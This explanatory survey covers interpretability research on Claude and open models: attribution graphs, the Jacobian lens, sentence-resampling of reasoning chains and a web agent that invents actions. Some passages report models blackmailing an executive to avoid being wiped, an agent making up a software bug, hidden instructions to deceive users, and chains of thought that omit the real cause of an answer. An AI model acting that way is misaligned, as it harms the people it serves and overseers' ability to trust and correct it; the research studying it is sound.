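Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change but didn't reliably predict the new digit. Suppressing the approximate features disrupted the estimate of size but didn't affect the last-digit path.

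The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one list of references, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The sum is 1959 + 36 = 1995, where 1959 is the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence of generalisation than another written sum would have been, because the same feature helps with addition in a very different format.

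The researchers also asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95. Its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before, including the approximate path, which the reply left out. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its data, while its method of adding came from whatever parameter changes improved its predictions. One exchange about one sum doesn't show how often this happens, and an incomplete graph can't rule out that some carrying took place. Still, the interventions show that the parallel paths affect the answer, so the model's account at best omits an important part.

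### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected Haiku, which outputs one token at a time, to improvise its rhymes, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

The graph traced the last word back to features active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features contributed to the final word and also helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, through features that usually precede a comparison. The model was therefore using the planned ending to choose the words before it.

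When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", one token at a time. This changed the final word only at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph. When they added "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. One of the published lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare" instead, so the feature may stand for the animal as well as the word.

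The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack the necessary features, or Haiku may plan some rhymes and improvise others. The 70% figure doesn't help distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures what happens after a researcher has supplied the plan. The plan for the carrot couplet reached only seven words ahead, so it is limited evidence of planning over longer texts.

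### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call this figure difficult to quantify. Even for those prompts, they say, their findings cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because "satisfying" is their own judgement, the figure can't be compared with the shares of explained behaviour that researchers report for other circuits.

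Someone with practice can spot the main mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes, and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up interventions take longer. The transcoder also has to exist first, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Google's Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on a single H100 chip. Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters as

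e × d² × (L² + 3L) / 2

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual stream and e is the number of features per layer divided by d. Going from 18 layers to 36 with the same d and e would therefore make the transcoder about 3.7 times as large.

The success rate also limits what we can conclude from a graph that shows no problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only slight evidence that it was safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

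### What the graphs leave out

Since the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, the graphs can't explain why a token draws on one earlier token and not another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The two-head circuit for repeated sequences explains more, since it would attend to "Sally" because that word followed the previous "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced Haiku's answer, (B), to features that mark the text after option B, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further work by hand found three features that are active on correct options, but the rest of the mechanism remained conjecture.

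Later research has made some progress on the first of these cases. Barez and colleagues cite several studies, one from 2025, suggesting that this kind of copying involves many interacting features, not just isolated heads. But they still list attention as an open problem for cross-layer transcoders.

Error terms leave a different gap, because they influence other nodes but the graph doesn't show what produces them. In one test, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Larger transcoders make smaller errors but take more compute, and it isn't clear how far the errors can be reduced this way. Barez and colleagues think transcoders haven't been tested enough on unfamiliar kinds of text. They also report that transcoders reproduce factual recall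 and syntax more faithfully than arithmetic or complex reasoning, so the approach is weaker on the behaviour this research most needs to explain.

A model's answer can also depend on features that are not active. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default when someone asks a question, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. Their inactivity is part of why the model answers, but a graph of active features doesn't show it. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which requires a good guess about what to compare. The public software library *circuit-tracer* also graphs only active features, so its users face the same difficulty.

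Each graph explains only one output token on one prompt. An answer of 300 words would need several hundred graphs, which would take several hundred hours or more to study by hand. One possible remedy is to study connections that hold across all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried this, but many of the strongest connections had no effect on the model because they joined features that were never active together. The results were clearer when they restricted the analysis to features involved in addition.

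Overly specific features make it even harder to generalise from one graph to another. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the language-independent groups were active on every prompt, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Two graphs can therefore look more different than the computations behind them.

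Lindsey and colleagues chose which cases to present, and they call them existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results. But they typically tried each intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which makes the confirmations look stronger than a single planned test would.

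Independent work could correct for this selection, and Anthropic made it easier in 2025 by releasing software for producing the graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Little has been done so far. Barez and colleagues list only a few later applications of cross-layer transcoders, including a study of how models judge that one number is greater than another and an analysis of multilingual representations. They attribute this to how hard the transcoders are to train and to use outside controlled settings. Outside researchers also can't repeat the three examples on Haiku itself, because Anthropic has not released its parameters.

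## Reading unspoken intermediate steps in Claude with the Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs are slow to study, and researchers must train a large transcoder before they can draw one. In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that takes less work and turns a model's activations at any layer into a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the key experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

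### How the lens turns an activation into words

After the last layer, a table of weights W turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to the stream at a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there. This works reasonably well near the end of the network, but earlier layers can use different directions for the same concept, and the logit lens often produces meaningless fragments there.

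The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the activation. For one text, the researchers calculate how much a tiny change to each number in the middle-layer stream would alter each number in the final stream, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They then average the tables over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

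J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the stream at the chosen layer and token t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at t or any later token t′. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Without J, this is the formula for the logit lens.

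Suppose the stream holds only two values, and W uses the first as the score for "web" and the second as the score for "spider". At a middle layer the stream is (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "web". But if later layers typically add 2 to the second value for every 1 in the first, J turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), and the Jacobian lens gives "spider".

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text partly reflects how that text uses a concept. A high score for a word in the averaged lens means that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later, though the model may not be about to say it.

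Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found more of these steps in every set, though its lead was small on two-step questions. For one question, the unspoken step was Mars and the answer was red. Both lenses found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only the Jacobian lens produced a readable word, "color", in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens is worse at predicting the model's next token, but the researchers don't regard this as a fault because they want to see the steps that come before the answer.

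In roughly the first third of the network, even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. In the last few layers, its readings switch to the token the model is about to output. The experiments therefore focus on the layers in between.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens at middle layers. To find out whether the model used it, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered "6".

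This test was similar to the California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but here the researchers also measured how often the swap works. On 50 two-step questions, they replaced the middle step with a random alternative of the same kind. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that the new step implied in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

The "spider" direction might have contained a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers made swaps at different depths in the model. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model identified the animal before working out the number of legs.

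The lens also detects planned rhymes, which Lindsey and colleagues had already found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned word influenced the words leading up to it.

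### Arithmetic while copying a sentence

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. Nothing in the copied sentence revealed the calculation, but partway through "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers and "seven" at even later ones. In the final layers it gave "edly", the rest of "crookedly".

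The target almost never appeared in the lens when the model was given no instruction about it, but mentioning it in the prompt was nearly as effective as telling the model to concentrate on it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can represent the steps of a calculation while writing about something else, and weaker evidence that it can direct its own processing on request.

Those results rely on readings alone, but for the longer calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers also intervened. On Opus 4.5, the lens gave 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. On Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model's top answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If inserting 63 had only pushed the model towards a particular output, both swaps would have given the same answer.

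For the first addition, by contrast, swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, and the sum, 21, appeared in the lens already computed. The model must have added the two numbers in some way that the lens does not detect.

### One representation, several questions

The researchers made the same swap, from "France" to "China", in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If the model stored a separate copy of "France" for each kind of question, changing one copy would have affected only one kind of answer.

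The swap worked best for countries. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of the 48 for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap. The model may process small numbers in a different way, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words. Either way, the evidence for a shared representation is much stronger for countries than for concepts in general.

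### A tenth of the variance

The lens has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough of these directions could rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only what a few of them, usually no more than 25, can rebuild when added together in positive amounts. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after allowing for what random directions would explain.

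Variance measures the size of a part of the activation, not its effect, so the lens could explain more or less than a tenth of the model's reasoning. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the representation of each item into its J-space part, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Replacing the J-space part with another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest did so in only 5%, although the researchers scaled both changes to the same size.

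The difference was smaller for two-step questions. Swapping the J-space part of the middle step changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials, and swapping the rest changed it in 28%. When the researchers repeated the second swap but held the J-space reading of the concept at its original value, the figure fell to 6%. This suggests that the larger part of the representation, which lies outside the J-space, affects the answer mostly by changing what later appears in the J-space.

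So the other nine-tenths can't be dismissed. It includes whatever computation gets from "spins webs" to "spider", which the lens doesn't explain. Gurnee and colleagues also built an attribution graph with the lens's directions as its features. Most of the influence on the output came through the remainder that those directions don't cover, and they judge the graph much less complete than graphs based on transcoders.

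### What the model can do without the J-space

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and its example of a famous author who wrote in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

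"Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of these tasks, including the ones that the swap did not affect. A word's appearance in the lens therefore does not prove that the model is using it for the task. Testing this requires an intervention, as it does with a probe.

Sometimes the model uses information that doesn't appear in the lens. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement didn't change where the model broke its lines.

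To suppress the J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten strongest directions at every token across a band of layers. They spared the directions for words that the model was likely to say next, so that they would not simply be blocking its answers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The effect on other tasks varied:

| Little affected | Worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 |
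|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging sentiment | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

The model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to the model not having to hold intermediate results in the J-space once it has written them down.

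Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as one between flexible and automatic processing. But they can't predict which kind of processing a new task will use, and they suggest that "automatic" could be provisionally defined as independent of the J-space. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The everyday meaning of "automatic" doesn't fit the results perfectly either, because they give recall of a single fact as an example, yet suppression hurt performance on trivia questions. It's also possible that suppression mainly harms answers the model has to produce itself, since most of the unaffected tasks offer the answer as an option or contain it in a passage.

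### Training the model on what it would say

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if asked should also change what it does when nobody asks. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through 10,000 tasks and asked it to reflect. They trained it only on written reflections that applied ethical principles to the situation, not on how to carry out the tasks.

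They then tested the model on transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. The model had to continue as that agent and summarise its progress, without being asked to reflect. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the lens's directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's score rose to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model's score at 0.25.

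This strongly supports the account because the researchers predicted an effect on behaviour that they had not trained directly, and then largely reversed it through the J-space. The results were less clear on a second test, in which hidden instructions told the model to mislead its users. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing a similar set of directions raised it only to 0.23. Removing them also made the untrained model more deceptive, so some of those directions already affected deception before the training.

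### A workspace defined by what it does

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that mostly work in parallel and without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function in Claude. The model can report the J-space's contents, change them on request, use them as steps in reasoning and apply them to different tasks. These contents make up only a small part of the model's activity.

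Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) doesn't claim that Claude is built like a brain. The researchers found no clearly separate specialised processes, and information passes through the layers of a transformer once, whereas the brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate. The paper also distinguishes access consciousness, which means that information is available for report and reasoning, from the capacity to have experiences, and says that the experiments don't show that Claude has experiences. Suppressing the J-space made Claude describe its own experience in a flatter, more mechanical way, but its descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way.

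Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They have a stake in the result, but they also raised objections to a draft of the paper, and Anthropic's team answered several with new experiments.

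One objection concerned ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the brain's workspace. The team gave the model blends of two country names in ordinary sentences. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, the activations usually settled close to one country or the other, even when the blend was equal. The part of the activation outside the J-space did the same slightly later and less sharply, so the switch isn't unique to the J-space.

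Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active directions was a lot for a workspace, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. Further tests showed that many directions can belong to one idea. After the model read a few animal names from an 80-word list, nearly all the animals on the list appeared in the lens, including ones it had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, only about six appeared at once, and only one or two at any single layer.

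A third experiment adapted a psychological test of conscious control. The prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked the model to name a country other than the one implied. Removing the implied country from the earlier J-space layers made the model about five times as likely to name it by mistake, but barely affected its ability to name that country when asked to. The J-space therefore seems to help the model avoid giving an obvious answer, which fits the theory better than if the J-space were simply a list of words to say.

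Four researchers who study possible consciousness in AI, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, are more cautious about the word "workspace". They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the last:

1. Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
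3. The stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including separate modules that all receive the same information.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second, and point out that the modules in the third have not been shown. Part of the case for a workspace is that MLPs in the middle layers amplify the lens's directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. But the lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so we would expect them to be unusually influential. Each could still exert that influence by a different route. Finding a common mechanism that determines what enters the J-space would help answer this objection, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found one.

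### Reproducing the results on open models

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the 113-number network and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team for language models, also wrote a commentary. According to Anthropic, he independently reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public). Reproducing some findings is useful evidence that they aren't peculiar to Claude, but the case for a workspace depends on many properties occurring together in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models have a J-space as rich as Claude's, or any at all.

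Further attempts should be easier than with cross-layer transcoders. Anthropic released code for the lens and the prompts from its experiments, and the website Neuronpedia offers a version that runs on open models. The lens also needs little data. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens averaged over just 10 texts outperformed the logit lens.

Some of the results also have precedents, which Gurnee and colleagues cite. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the middle step of a two-step question, then changed the answer by altering that step. Wendler and colleagues found intermediate steps close to English when a model was processing other languages. These studies support the claim that models use word-like intermediate steps, but not the larger claim about a workspace.

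### What the lens can't see

Each direction in the lens corresponds to a single token, so the lens has no direction for a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". On two-step questions, reading and swapping the intermediate step both became much less successful as its name grew longer.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". They collected passages that lead up to a particular word and used the average activation just before it to calculate a direction for the whole word. They could then swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which they couldn't do using only the first token of each name. But researchers must choose the vocabulary in advance, and the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of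 the steps before it.

Even a complete vocabulary would leave out how concepts relate to each other. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which of them has the legs, or whether the model is recalling a fact or rejecting a guess. The lack of readable words in the first third of the network may mean that the model hasn't yet formed concepts it could put into words, or that it represents them in a way the averaged Jacobian fails to capture.

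A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. Anthropic has used the lens in safety audits, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as counting the characters in a line does. Some readings also make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether they are noise or content they have failed to recognise. They haven't measured how often this happens, so the lens can't be compared on this point with attribution graphs, which gave satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts.

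## Explaining reasoning that runs over thousands of written words

Attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens both examine single passes through a model. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer, may need thousands of passes for one question. The software also picks each token partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce different reasoning and a different answer. Even a perfect explanation of every pass in one response would therefore describe only one of the ways the model might have reasoned.

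In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) study sentences instead of forward passes. A sentence usually contains one step of reasoning, whereas a token contains less and a paragraph may contain several. They gave DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

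### How much one sentence changes the answer

To measure a sentence's importance, the researchers cut the response off just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They do the same with the sentence left in place. Some continuations in the first group simply make the same point in other words, so the researchers discard those, using another model to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. They then compare the answers in the two groups with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

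importance = sum over all answers of p′ × ln(p′ / p)

Here p is the share of continuations that reach a given answer when the sentence is present, and p′ is the share when the model writes something different in its place.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a problem has two likely answers, 19 and 20. With the sentence in place, 80 of the 100 continuations answer 19. Without it, 40 continuations restate the sentence and 60 say something else. Of those 60, 24 answer 19, which is 40%. The sentence's importance is:

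0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) = −0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38

If the researchers had kept the 40 restatements, and 80% of those had also led to the answer 19, the share of 19s would have been 56% and the importance only 0.15. A sentence whose absence lowered the share from 80% to 78% would score about 0.001.

Cutting the text is a clean intervention because a transformer keeps no information that it couldn't recompute from the text so far. But it takes a lot of computing, since sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of an average-length response would mean generating 14,400 continuations.

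An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations matter most by that test. In resampling, the decision to do a calculation matters more, because the calculation may be almost inevitable once the model has made that decision.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. A base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, so the model started towards an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The model's expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model set out to convert the number to decimal (419,430) and from there to binary. The older test missed this turning point because the model had not yet done the conversion.

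### Plans and doubts matter more than calculations

Across the 20 responses, plans and expressions of uncertainty (including backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake") had the most influence on the final answer. Recalled facts and calculations had less influence, although calculations were the most common type, at 33% of sentences. Plans made up 16% and expressions of uncertainty 14%. A smaller reasoning model based on Llama showed a similar pattern.

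The same method can measure a sentence's effect on later sentences. While solving a problem about counting the digits in a book's page numbers, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." Writing this sentence made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go through all its steps again.

These results apply to problems whose outcome was still open. Bogdan and colleagues chose questions that the model sometimes got wrong, and they ignored everything after the point where it had settled on an answer. These choices may explain an apparent conflict with work by Kang and colleagues. According to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Kang and colleagues found that models reflecting on their work mostly confirm the answer they already have. In *Thought Anchors*, too, sentences that checked earlier work tended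 to come late and had little influence on the answer.

The researchers also looked inside the model for what makes some sentences influence later ones more than others do. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, usually plans, doubts and checks. Switching off 512 of these heads, out of 1,920 in the model, lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems from 64% to 28%. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but producing it required switching off over a quarter of the model's heads. The attention a sentence received from these heads also correlated only weakly with its measured influence on later sentences (a rank correlation of 0.22). The heads therefore explain at most a small part of why some sentences matter more.

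### Removing an idea that the model would repeat

If a researcher removes a sentence, the model may express the same idea later, which makes the sentence look less important than the idea is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore cut the text again wherever the idea returns, and count the rounds needed to eliminate it. They then calculate importance using only the continuations in which the idea never comes back.

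They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Their chains of thought contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which seems to suggest that a drive for self-preservation causes the blackmail.

The researchers tested four open reasoning models, using 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, which in the example with two answers would be a shift of two or three percentage points from 80%. Sentences that planned the blackmail were more important. The simpler measure, which ignores repetition, had given every kind of sentence roughly the same importance.

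This is good evidence that the blackmail doesn't depend on the model writing that it must survive, but much weaker evidence about whether self-preservation plays a role. The emails announcing the wipe were still in the prompt, and the model could respond to them without writing its motive down. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an unwritten motive, and they call the result suggestive.

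They also tried to prevent the blackmail by inserting doubts and ethical considerations into the chain of thought. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other chains barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences taken from the model's own resamples at the same point worked much better, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. A model may ignore a sentence from elsewhere even though it would have acted on the same thought in its own words. Earlier studies that edited chains of thought by hand could therefore have underestimated how much the text matters. The advantage of the model's own sentences may be limited to decisions like these, because on maths problems they left the next steps unchanged more often (32%) than handwritten sentences did (9%).

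### When the text leaves out the cause

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer and still leave out part of the reason for it. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it omits or misstates something that affected the answer.

*Thought Branches* describes an experiment on this that used multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The researchers found 40 questions on which the hint raised R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's chance of giving the suggested wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the chain's first sentence into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

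The more of the chain Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning" and argue that it is real reasoning with a bias.

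Alternatively, the model may have settled on the hinted answer early and then written a justification for it. Macar and colleagues object that, more than 80% of the time, hints of this kind don't change the answer. But the gradual increase doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because a one-sided justification would also become more persuasive as it went on. Researchers would have to look at the model's activations to find out when it settled on an answer.

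Comparing many chains of thought can reveal a bias that no single chain mentions. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job. Each of eight CVs had several versions, identical except for the name, which suggested a particular gender and ethnicity. Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought for each version and grouped similar sentences. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" made a yes up to 7.5 percentage points more likely, perhaps because it specified that the decision was about an interview and not about hiring. The model wrote some kinds of sentence more often for one group of applicants than for another. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. The 77.5% figure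 comes from a regression, which shows an association but doesn't test causation.

*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) is more sceptical of written reasoning, concluding that models may often rationalise an answer they already know or expect. In its experiments, models did well when the prompt included the final answer, but had great difficulty working it out from the reasoning steps alone. However, most of the evidence comes from one dataset, and it concerns how models use reasoning that someone else supplies, which may differ from how they use their own.

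Macar and colleagues credit earlier work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) with showing that chains of thought can omit information that affected the answer. Those earlier studies compare what a model writes with how it behaves. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it claimed to have carried the 1, but only internal evidence could show what it did instead.

### What researchers have found inside reasoning models

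Researchers studying the internals of reasoning models often look for directions in the activations that correspond to behaviours such as backtracking and reflection. Hu and colleagues report that several teams have found such directions and used them to steer models. Steering works best after the model has finished restating the problem, and steering too strongly can return the model to its original behaviour. Probes can also detect whether the model's answer is correct, and this information seems closely related to when the model reflects on its work.

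Ward and colleagues found directions for backtracking in base models, which have not had the extra training that produces reasoning models. Hu and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that base models already have many of the necessary abilities, and that the extra training mainly teaches them when to use those abilities. Other studies in the survey suggest that reasoning models use about as many of their layers as base models do. If so, reasoning models gain more from writing more than from doing more computation per token, which makes the text more valuable evidence.

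A direction in a model's activations that makes it backtrack explains little of a long piece of reasoning. It doesn't show why the model backtracked at sentence 13 of its reasoning on a particular problem, or what the model would have done otherwise. Resampling can show what the model would have done instead, without access to the activations.

### A web agent that invents page elements

The difficulties grow when a model acts as an agent, because each action changes what it sees next. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied the field's standard tools to one kind of failure, in which an agent chooses an action that isn't available. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the available actions, and the model had to write one sentence of reasoning and choose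 an action from the list. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, for example, the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't among its options, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these invented actions before the agent had written anything. Given one invented and one valid action, it would score the invented one higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the later layers, the logit lens showed the invented actions converging on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". This hints that the model chose an element that would suit its goal and that many websites have, without checking whether this page had one.

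The researchers couldn't find a circuit that explained the agent's invented actions. When they disrupted single MLPs or attention heads, the agent produced invalid actions, but these were mostly garbled strings, unlike its natural mistakes. They then tried dozens of combinations of changes. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLPs. It corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

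They had more success finding which part of the prompt mattered. Adding noise to the list of actions roughly halved the probability that the model would write "Search", while adding noise to the task description barely changed it. But this doesn't identify what about the list caused the model's mistake. In about half of the valid steps, corrupting the list made no difference because the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history.

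Standard interventions copy activations between two runs that differ in one respect, but the researchers couldn't construct such pairs. When they removed the agent's chosen action from the list, it invented a replacement only 38% of the time. By the next step, the two runs were usually on different parts of the website, so comparing them was no longer meaningful. An SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text didn't help, because the features that best separated invented from valid actions were mostly linked to unrelated words.

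Steering the agent along a probe's direction just as it began to name the page element corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At the agent's original error rate, that would reduce invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%. These figures are rough, because the percentages are consistent with a test set containing only about 40 invented actions. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format, the same steering corrected only 58%, so the direction evidently reflected the format as well as the mistake.

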